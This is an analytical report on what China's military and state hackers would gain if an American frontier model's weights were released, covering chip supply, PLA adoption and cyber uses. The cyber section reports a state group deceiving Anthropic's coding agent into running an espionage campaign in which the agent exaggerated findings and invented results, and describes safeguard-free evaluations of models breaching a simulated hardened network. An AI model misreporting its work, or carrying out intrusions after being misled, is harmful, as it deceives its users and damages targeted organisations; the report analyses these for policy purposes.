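Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot publishes them in a 4-bit format. A version for Huawei's chips takes up 1.49 terabytes, according to *Kimi-K3*, a user guide for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models.

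Disk space is cheap, but running the model requires holding its weights in the AI chips' own fast memory, and no single chip has room for all of them. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the earlier B200s. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes running it on 16 H200s, which are older still. The weights filled 103 of each chip's 141 gigabytes, leaving 38 for everything else, including the model's record of each conversation.

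Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, 104 billion according to Moonshot AI. Most of its layers contain 896 small networks, called experts, and use 16 of them per token. Using so few experts reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the others.

This design is inefficient with few users. A chip spends much of its time reading weights from memory, and it can use one reading for several conversations. Each expert handles only about one token per step with 64 conversations (64 × 16 ÷ 896), compared with about 18 with 1,000 conversations. vLLM's developers measured 111 tokens per second for a single user on eight chips, or 14 per chip, and more than 2,000 per chip in set-ups tuned for many users.

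For this reason, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators (AI chips). Commey concludes that anyone without such a cluster can download the model but is still far from being able to use it. That is true of a small hospital, but 64 is the number for efficient service, and the model can run on fewer. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000, so the eight chips needed for one working copy cost about $320,000. Most governments could afford that, though they would still have to obtain the chips.

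### One user, a ministry and a research programme

The vLLM guide for Huawei's chips describes a set-up of four Atlas 800 A3 servers that together handle up to 64 conversations at once. Each server has the equivalent of eight Ascend 910C chips, so the set-up has 32. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measures chips in H100-equivalents, which compare their peak arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100. On that scale, a 910C counts for about 0.77.

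The table scales this set-up to three users. It assumes that a ministry has 10,000 staff, a tenth of whom use the model at any moment, and that a national research programme runs 100,000 AI agents day and night.

| User | Conversations at once | Huawei servers | Ascend 910C chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person or a small team | Up to 64 | 4 | 32 | 25 |
| Ministry | 1,000 | 64 | 512 | 390 |
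| National research programme | 100,000 | 6,250 | 50,000 | 38,000 |

These figures are rough. The guide does not claim that its set-up is the most efficient one, and larger clusters should serve more conversations per chip. But the set-up limits each conversation to about 133,000 tokens, while Kimi K3 can handle a million. Research agents that need longer conversations would each use more memory.

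### How much inference compute China has

Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk, counted every source he could find and estimated that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies made about 900,000 of the 2.8 million, and China bought or smuggled a similar number from abroad. Chinese companies rent the remaining million or so in foreign data centres, where a state would hesitate to run anything secret. For smuggled chips alone, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher estimate, 660,000 against Zakaria's roughly 450,000.

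In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated that inference for China's AI services would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He also arrived at a total stock of 2.8 million, but only by assuming that a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10% or 30% would have given 5.6 million or 1.9 million, so the agreement between the two totals is weak evidence for either.

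Corvino's estimate of the inference load is more useful here. The research programme in the table would add about 16% to that load, and the ministry would add less than 0.2%. He concluded that China may have ample computing power for inference but still be short of the best chips for training.

H100-equivalents also understate what some Chinese-owned chips can do. China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are slow at arithmetic but read memory quickly. Zakaria counts them as 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet says one H20 is arguably better than an H100 for inference.

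Any spare capacity may not last. Corvino notes that the world's use of tokens has grown about fivefold a year. If China's use grew at that rate, its continuous load would reach nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make chips worth 880,000 H100-equivalents during the year, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that inference particularly needs. Chinese factories can supply enough of it for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026.

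### Moving a model to Chinese chips

A released American model will probably come with software for Nvidia's chips. vLLM could run Kimi K3 on Nvidia and AMD hardware the day the weights came out. Running a model on Huawei's chips takes extra work because their software is less mature. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that the Huawei version of vLLM is a separate program that rewrites large parts of the original. It supports only some of the original's features, and the supported features change from version to version.

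DeepSeek V4 shows that Chinese engineers can adapt a model to run on Chinese chips. McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, says V4's most novel feature is its optimisation for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training on Ascend chips is harder. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on them and went back to Nvidia's chips after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models on a Huawei cluster, so developers can at least use Huawei's chips to adapt a model that has already been trained.

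DeepSeek could run V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips but had too few of them to offer it widely. At the launch in April 2026, it admitted it could not serve the larger version, V4-Pro, to most customers. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to cut prices later in the year as Huawei made more of its new Ascend 950 chips. By August, V4-Pro was available in DeepSeek's app, and DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would charge half as much outside peak hours. The discount suggests its chips were still busy at peak times.

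Adapting the American model to Huawei's chips adds to s, the delay between download and use, but only for use on those chips. In the meantime, the rival can run the model on its Nvidia chips.

### What one long run costs

AISI estimated that a single attempt at its simulated network attacks, using up to 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A cheaper run may achieve less, and V4-Pro did not get as far into the 32-step network as the Claude models. But on short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro still cost only $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

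The $1.19 probably reflects DeepSeek's pricing more than the cost of running the model. In a long run, the model rereads mostly the same text at each step, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. DeepSeek had cut its price for such text by 90% in April, and Quartz (2026) also reported a temporary 75% discount on V4-Pro. Another company hosting the August version of the same model charges $0.07 to $0.13 per million tokens for repeated text (Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*). At those rates, 100 million tokens would cost at least $7 to $13, or 6 to 11 times DeepSeek's price. McGuire suspects that government subsidies also help keep DeepSeek's prices low.

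Commey points out that none of these figures includes the cost of buying chips, paying operators or getting access to a target. Even so, $85 is trivial for an intelligence service compared with the roughly 20 hours a human expert would need.

The number of chips needed is small too. Corvino assumes that one H100-equivalent processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour, so a run of 100 million tokens takes 125 chip-hours. A service that made 10,000 such runs a year would need about 143 H100-equivalents running continuously. Even if a model as large as Kimi K3 needed ten times as many chips, that would be only 0.6% of China's estimated inference load.

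### When scarce chips limit the value of a release

McGuire argues that a model's price doesn't matter if the developer cannot serve it to many customers. Moonshot had the same trouble as DeepSeek. Three days after launching Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, Scientific American reported. If Chinese companies cannot run their own best models for everyone who wants them, an American release will not let them serve many more people.

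For these mass-market services, a release helps only if the new model does more with each chip than the one it replaces. A larger model might serve fewer people with the same chips. Horowitz, McGuire's colleague, thinks national power will depend on spreading good-enough models quickly and widely. If he is right, a small, efficient American release could be worth more to China's economy than a huge one.

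Chip shortages at DeepSeek and Moonshot are poor evidence of whether the Chinese state could run the model, because the state can take chips from less urgent uses for its own work. Hacking and intelligence analysis may need only a few copies of it.

| Use | Chips needed | How far scarcity limits a release's value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, or secret analysis by a small team | Tens to hundreds | Hardly at all |
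| A ministry's daily work | Hundreds | Slightly |
| Automated research with many copies | Tens of thousands or more | Substantially |
| Consumer and business services | Hundreds of thousands | Heavily |

If a state has only a few hundred suitable chips, the shortage would already limit how much the ministry could run the model. The ministry could rent more chips abroad, but it would then depend on a foreign provider again.

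A release may also free chips that the rival would have used for training. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, and Corvino raises this by half, to 4.2 million, to allow for underreporting. That would be enough for about 33,000 runs of the length AISI priced. A model at today's frontier takes far more computing power to train than V3 did, so a release could free much more chip time.

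China's leading laboratories would probably not cancel their next models because an American company had published one. Even a laboratory that stopped developing models altogether could at most double its inference if it had divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference, as Epoch AI found OpenAI did in 2025. Any chips that a release frees can either run models or train the rival's next one, so an analyst who has already counted them as months gained in training should not count them again here.

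Huawei's chips are a better reason to think release eases the shortage. They are difficult to use for training a frontier model but can run one, so a release lets China run a better model on them without using the scarce Nvidia chips that training requires. This matters more as Huawei takes over the Chinese market. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), the company expected its AI processor sales to grow by at least 60% in 2026, while Nvidia's share collapsed.

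An analyst can account for chips by multiplying q, the model's usefulness, by the share of the intended work that the rival has enough chips to run. If China could spare only 10,000 H100-equivalents for the research programme, it could run about a quarter of the agents. It would lose less than three-quarters of the value, since it would presumably assign the most valuable work to those agents. For hacking, the share is close to one, so q needs no adjustment.

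The same calculation favours the United States when a Chinese company publishes a model. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, so American hosts can offer Kimi K3 to far more people than Moonshot can.

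## Assessing military and intelligence-analysis uses

China has enough chips to run a released model for its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). How much the PLA gains from an American release therefore depends on whether it would use the model regularly and whether a better model would improve work it can already do with Chinese models.

### Telling an experiment from a working system

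Public evidence about the PLA's use of AI comes mostly from research papers, patents and procurement notices, which support different conclusions.

| Evidence | What an analyst can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Someone built and tried a prototype | Whether any unit uses it |
| Patent application | Someone designed a system | Whether it exists |
| Tender | A unit wants the system | Whether a supplier delivered it |
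| Contract award or repeat order | The military is paying for it | Whether it works well enough to rely on |
| Use in exercises or operations | Forces have adopted it | How much it improves results |

In October 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether all the products described in them existed. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of CSET, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets, many gave suppliers only three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The paper concludes that many were probably for trials and prototypes. The researchers had no access to classified requests and could not tell which of the published ones led to anything the PLA adopted. The requests also range from language models to autonomous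 vehicles, so only some concern the kind of model that a developer might release.

Suppliers' claims need particular caution. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes Tianji, a military model from the Chinese contractor DataExa. It reports that a PLA command centre used Tianji to assess threats, assign targets and judge the damage in eight seconds. The newsletter cites no independent test, and its illustrations come from DataExa. Similarly, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify this, and even if it is true, the speed is not evidence that the assessments were good.

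The evidence is better for TRS, a Chinese company that sells software for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news and social media. According to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, TRS's annual report listed several defence departments and two military universities among the customers for its intelligence model. This suggests that TRS has sold the model, though a university may have bought it for research or teaching.

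### What researchers built on Llama

ChatBIT is the best-known military model built on an American release. Six Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described it in a paper in June 2024. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military dialogue records to help analysts process intelligence and answer commanders' questions.

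ChatBIT's base model was probably the first Llama, although news reports called it Llama 2. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang) dates the base model's release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out, and *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites the original Llama paper. That would make the base model about sixteen months old when the ChatBIT paper appeared.

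The researchers reported that ChatBIT did better than Vicuna-13B, another chat model built on Llama. Vicuna's makers had claimed that it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. Cheung, who works at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, says the ChatBIT researchers used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. In one example, ChatBIT correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that Vicuna got wrong. These results are reasonable evidence that fine-tuning helped with military questions, but they do not show that ChatBIT was nearly as good as ChatGPT in general, because the researchers compared ChatBIT with a general chat model on the subject they had trained ChatBIT for.

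Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is unfair because Llama had already been trained on about a trillion tokens before the researchers fine-tuned it to make ChatBIT. More seriously, Haver reports that the researchers themselves considered current language models too prone to inventing facts for direct use in open-source intelligence. They also did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service.

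Meta's reply, that one outdated model was irrelevant given China's spending on AI, is convincing in the case of ChatBIT. By June 2024, 01.AI's Yi-34B had been public for seven months, and the researchers could have built on it instead. But the reply depends on the model being outdated, so it does not apply to the months in 2023 when Llama was ahead of Chinese models, or to a new American release at the frontier.

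Others in the defence sector used Llama. Two researchers at the state aviation group AVIC used Llama 2 to train software for jamming enemy radar in air combat. Llama 2 chose the general settings for the jamming, and separate programs trained by reinforcement learning reacted to the enemy's moves. Cheung reports that this raised the reward score in a simulation by about 25% to 31%. A simulation's designers decide what earns a reward, so the gain would carry over to real combat only if the simulation closely resembles it. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops, and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology applied for a patent on processing satellite images with 7-billion-parameter Llama models.

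AVIC's paper and the satellite patent application both date from October 2024, when Llama 2 was fifteen months old. Either the researchers did not need a newer model, or they had started the work when Llama 2 was new. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) estimates that Chinese academic and military journals publish results one to two years after the work is done. A model that is old when a paper appears may therefore have been a good one when the experiment was run.

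### The move to domestic models

Chinese military developers never depended on Llama alone. In October 2023, according to Haver, DataExa's development platform included Llama, the Chinese model ChatGLM, and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project. DataExa used ChatGLM for its intelligence chatbot. A research institute owned by NORINCO also chose ChatGLM as the base for a model meant to support every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation. A military research centre's patent application from December 2024 mentions foreign models as well as three Chinese model families.

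DeepSeek released its V3 model that month and R1 in January 2025. The first PLA procurement documents to mention DeepSeek appeared in February, and by late May Haver had counted more than 150 references in records from the PLA and the defence industry. That figure counts some documents more than once, but it was far higher than the number for Qwen or ChatGLM. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools in six months. The PLA's procurement platform publishes roughly 25,000 notices each day, so these were a tiny share of the total.

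The PLA has since sought a wider range of models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), summarising a report by two US House committees, describes a PLA project from May 2026 that sought to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet connection. Two months later, a notice asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records.

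This history partly supports both sides of the dispute over open releases. Military researchers used American models when those were ahead, and most developers turned to Chinese models once those were good enough. For any task that Kimi or DeepSeek can already do well, the PLA has a substitute, so an American release adds almost nothing.

The change probably had other causes besides quality. The Chinese government wants what Chinese writers call "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology, and many military tenders require domestic products. But ChatGLM was also Chinese and never attracted comparable demand, so politics alone cannot explain DeepSeek's popularity. DeepSeek's fame after R1 may account for part of it. Qwen was also a strong Chinese model but hardly appeared in the tenders Reuters saw, so the number of tenders that name a model is a poor guide to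 its quality.

Model names can also hide American technology. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a PLA laboratory that asked in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to do research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. The first name probably refers to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model and published that January. If so, the laboratory was using American weights under a Chinese name, which an analyst who classifies models only by brand would miss.

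Some contractors changed models quickly. TRS says it first adopted a DeepSeek model in April 2024, and it announced a version with R1 about seven weeks after R1's release. The delay *s* between downloading a model and using it may therefore be short when a contractor already has a product to put it in. These dates come from TRS's own announcements and do not show how soon PLA analysts began to use the new version.

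### Learning from closed American models

Chinese military researchers have also used American models whose weights they could not download. In a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, Reuters found military researchers training Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

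Cheung's 2026 study describes several such experiments. Members of a PLA unit that may belong to the Rocket Force used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train small models to summarise computer code. They reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Cheung also says researchers at the North University of China, which began as a school for the arms industry, distilled Claude into a program for monitoring social media, but the footnote cites a paper on a different subject, so the details need checking. Haver found a patent application in which the Academy of Military Science proposed using GPT-3.5 Turbo's interface to fine-tune a model that would turn online news into data on political and economic events.

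In the code and social media experiments, researchers copied one narrow skill into a small model. For work like this, the PLA does not need an American developer to publish its weights. Cheung thinks the papers show the least that Chinese researchers can now do, because papers come out some time after the work is done. Even so, the study concludes that distilling Western models is important to Chinese AI but not decisive.

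Querying an American service is much less suitable for secret material. NORINCO's research institute wanted to train its intelligence model on public sources, spies' reports and intercepted signals. That calls for a model it can run on its own computers. Chinese open models meet that need, so an American release would be useful only if it were better.

### What holds back military adoption

If the PLA's main problem is a shortage of good data or reliable testing, a better model will help less than its test scores suggest. Bresnick (2024) studied 59 papers in which Chinese defence experts discussed such obstacles, in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The experts worried about collecting and managing military data, and about poor sensors, insecure networks, weak technical standards and inadequate testing. Many also doubted that commanders could trust AI systems, and some feared that untrustworthy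 ones would kill civilians or hit friendly forces.

The experts wrote between 2020 and 2022, before capable chatbots were widely available. Their concerns about language understanding or image recognition may be out of date, but a better model does not provide missing military data or repair a network.

Later Chinese sources describe some of the same problems. In 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that their field had too little suitable training text and that training models on state secrets was difficult. By 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation, some military experts considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and said that the "more compact" V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the experts were presumably comparing smaller variants. Defence institutes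 also complained of unstable response times and of tests too small to give reliable results.

A better model would reduce some of these faults. If it reasons well and invents fewer facts, its output needs less checking and commanders have more reason to trust it. But they need tests to tell whether a model has improved, and a unit with poor tests may reject a good model or accept a bad one.

The PLA's own organisation may be another obstacle. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* questions whether the PLA has enough skilled staff and suggests that its centralised decision-making may limit what it gains from AI advice. Probasco and colleagues, however, think the PLA is especially interested in such advice because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement. A model could therefore help, but inexperienced officers may also be less able to notice its errors.

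Probasco and colleagues at CSET argue that the United States could lead in models and still fall behind in military use of AI, which implies that adoption matters a great deal. McFaul and Bresnick, also at CSET, argue that slowing China's best laboratories would hamper the PLA, because it uses their models. Both arguments can hold if the PLA needs a good model and the ability to use it. But the procurement records cannot show how much a given improvement in the model would help. Measuring that would require giving similar units different models for the same work and comparing the results, and nobody has published such a test for the PLA.

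An American model raises further problems of trust. The PLA can run it offline, which stops data leaking to the developer, but would still have to consider whether it contains hidden behaviour. Researchers at China's national police university warned that ChatGPT could spread "Western capitalist values" in intelligence work. Haver points out that a model trained to follow the Communist Party's line may instead make analysis less objective. An American model might therefore explain Washington's intentions better than an equally capable Chinese one, but Chinese officials may be reluctant to use it for that.

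### Which tasks need the best model

A task needs only an adequate model if further improvement would barely change the result. CSET's own study is an example from intelligence analysis. Probasco and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, to identify and translate the PLA's requests, and then checked many of the documents against the original Chinese. A better model might have made fewer mistakes but probably would not have changed their conclusions.

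Much of what the PLA has asked for is similar. McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, extract key information, write documents, answer questions, compare images and analyse flight paths. Current Chinese models can do most of the language work on that list.

A better model matters more when a task has many steps and nobody checks each one. Suppose an AI agent is investigating a foreign weapons programme in 20 steps, and one mistake at any step spoils the result. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the investigation correctly in 36% of attempts. At 99% per step, the figure rises to 82%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the agent never catches its own. Two models with similar accuracy on short questions can therefore differ widely in how often they complete long investigations correctly.

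The best model may also be worth a lot in weapons research. A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The gap between Chinese and American models is also wide in science. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly twice as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro on the test of scientific work in Amazon's comparison. If Astra's weights became public, the PLA's engineers might gain more from them than its translators would. The test did not cover weapons design, though, and engineers still have to build and test whatever a model suggests.

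The largest models are often useless for equipment in the field, because a drone or vehicle has little room for computing hardware and may lose its connection to headquarters. DataExa sells Tianji in sizes from 7 billion to more than 130 billion parameters, and the PLA's satellite patent application used models at the bottom of that range. For such equipment, a small American model that performed unusually well for its size could be worth more than a frontier model.

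The table gives rough judgements of what the PLA would gain if an American company published a model at today's public frontier.

| Use | Model needed | What the release would add |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, sorting, routine documents | Adequate | Almost nothing |
| Intelligence summaries that people check | Adequate, though accuracy saves work | A modest saving in checking time |
| Long investigations by AI agents | Best available | Up to 6–12 months of better results |
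| Weapons research | Best available | Up to 6–12 months of faster work on some problems |
| Control of drones and vehicles | Small, fast and reliable | Little, unless the model also works well in a small version |

The earlier estimate is that China will need 6 to 12 months to match American models in general reasoning and research. The PLA might benefit for less time than that, because any extra months it spent on security checks for an American model would shorten its head start. It would gain more if it had approved the model in advance for a few specialist teams, which could start work within weeks.

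CSET has found that the PLA is requesting AI for a very wide range of uses, so even a small improvement in each could add up. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that analysts should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. That is the right way to judge how dangerous the PLA's use of AI is, but it would greatly overstate the value of one American release, because most of the abilities it would find come from models China already has.

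## Assessing cyber espionage and cyberattack uses

A few months' lead may be worth more to a state's hackers than to any of its other AI users. Getting a translation model seven months early saves seven months of translators' time, regardless of when those months fall. But a software flaw lets a hacker into a system only until someone fixes it, so the first state to get a model that is good at finding flaws can exploit some that will be fixed before others have an equally good model.

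There are many such openings. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* notes that Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges users of business software to strengthen their defences, ideally within a few months, before adversaries exploit the flaws that new models reveal.

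### How a lead turns into openings

Suppose a developer keeps a model private but lets software makers and security teams use it. The model can find N flaws that would be useful to a rival. Defenders close them at a rate of µ (mu) per month, so the average flaw lasts 1/µ months. If the rival gets an equivalent model L months later, some of the flaws will have gone:

flaws lost by waiting = N × (1 − e^(−µL))

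If there are 100 flaws at the start (N), the average flaw lasts four months and the rival must wait seven months to begin looking (L), the rival loses 83 flaws and finds only 17 still open. If the developer had published the weights at the start, the rival could have begun looking for all 100 then. If the average flaw lasts two years, the rival loses only 25 by waiting seven months.

The calculation assumes that defenders use the model to fix flaws while the rival waits. If they don't, the flaws stay unpatched, and releasing the model only lets the rival find them seven months sooner. There are also always more flaws to fix, because programmers write new ones and better models find old ones that earlier models missed.

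Commey points out that a patch protects a system only once someone has tested and installed it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in May 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. An organisation that takes months to install patches therefore remains exposed to publicly known flaws.

### What the best models can do

Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

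| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and AISI gave them a goal and no further guidance. It had deliberately planted no way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack:

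- Automated security software ran on the network, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.
- A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

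AISI also tested the models with their safeguards switched off. The results therefore overstate the risk from ordinary use of a hosted service, but this is the right test for an open release, because a state that downloads the weights can remove the safeguards itself.

The lack of an active response in the test matters more for espionage, since a spy usually wants to stay unnoticed for months. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, AISI said the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection or keep access to a live network. The NCSC thought such attacks would probably be detectable, and said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it also thought it possible, perhaps probable, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks.

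The results may also understate what a state could do. Zorz reports that a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which would be the most useful figure for a state that already employs skilled hackers.

Other tests show the same rapid improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares how well that model and GPT-5.6 Sol find unknown flaws in real products. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the most difficult group.

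OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI's *path to astra* defines a Critical model as one that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. AISI's results support the rating under the second condition, while Irregular's suggest that the models may not yet be close to meeting the first.

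### How much of this China already has

The best comparison with a Chinese model comes from AISI's older and weaker network, a 32-step simulation called The Last Ones. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's subsequent tests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the British and American tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

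A model that succeeds once in ten attempts can still be useful, because 22 independent attempts give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts in a simulation cost only money, but each one on a real network may alert the target. A reliable model is therefore worth much more to a spy than the money it saves on repeated attempts.

Repeated attempts did not help GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. No Chinese model has a published result on that network, so it is unclear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 could break into it. Kimi K3's performance on the easier network suggests that it would fail on Zero Energy. If OpenAI published GPT-6.2 Astra's weights now, Chinese hackers could probably attack hardened networks automatically, which no Chinese model yet lets them do.

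Even without the release, a rival state might not have to wait long for this ability. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027, which fits the earlier estimate that China would take five to nine months to catch up in this field. But AISI warned that its measurement of open models' lag could not be used to predict whether they would reproduce the more recent jumps in closed models' abilities.

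### Chinese state hackers and an American model

State hackers also use models whose weights they do not have. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology and chemical companies, financial firms and government bodies. Woodward and Rogoyski call the campaign the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale.

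The group deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the hackers had to check them. The group used mostly simple, openly available software tools, but the way it coordinated them and the number of targets it could attack were new.

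A state with strong laboratories had therefore turned to a foreign model. Quality is one likely reason, since AISI found open models 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks in 2025. Convenience may explain the choice just as well, because Anthropic offered a finished coding agent and ran it on its own computers, so the group did not need to find chips or set up a model. The group may also have used Chinese models for other work that Anthropic could not see.

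A company that hosts a model can notice abuse and report it, but no provider sees what a state does with a model that the state runs on its own computers. Closed models will therefore appear in more documented cases than open ones even if hackers use both equally, which limits what anyone can infer from the public record.

The case supports the argument that release matters little, because the group got a leading model's help without the weights. But the group risked being detected by Anthropic, as it was in September 2025, and it would not have run that risk with downloaded weights.

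More recent attacks involve both open and closed models. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine widely available hacking software with cheap, capable open models or with closed models from illegal resellers. The warning concerned attackers in general, including criminals, so it does not show how much states gained.

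### Giving defenders a head start

A developer that intends to publish a model can first give it to selected defenders. Commey calculates the chance that such a defender-first window works for a typical defender. The defender has to put its protection in place before the rival gets a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights:

chance of success = µ/(µ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(µ + λ)τ))

Here µ is the rate at which the defender puts protection in place, τ is the length of the window, and λ is the rival's substitution rate, as before. The fraction µ/(µ + λ) is the chance that the defender finishes before the rival. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the two finishes before publication.

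In Commey's example, µ is 0.5 per year, so defenders take two years on average. The rival's rate is 4 per year, an average wait of three months, and the window lasts one year:

0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) = 0.111 × 0.989 = 0.110

If defenders take two years on average to get ready, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time. An endless window would hardly do better, because the rival will usually have its substitute long before the defenders are ready. If the defenders took three months on average, a one-year window would succeed about half the time.

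Commey chose those rates to show how a long window can have almost no effect. An average wait of seven months is more realistic for China and a model at today's frontier. The table applies the formula to that wait.

| Defender's average time to put protection in place | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 66% | 76% | 78% |
| 6 months | 33% | 45% | 53% |
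| 12 months | 18% | 27% | 34% |

For a defender that needs two months, extending the window from six months to a year adds only two percentage points. Cutting a slow defender's average time from a year to two months adds far more, however long the window is. This supports the NCSC's advice, as reported by KBY Technologies, to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.

The formula treats the rival's wait as random. If China would take exactly seven months, a six-month window would protect a defender who takes two months on average to act 95% of the time, not 76%. Other simplifications give reason to expect worse results than the table shows. Commey's model leaves out faulty fixes and leaks from the selected defenders, and it assumes that every defender eventually acts, though some old systems never receive a patch.

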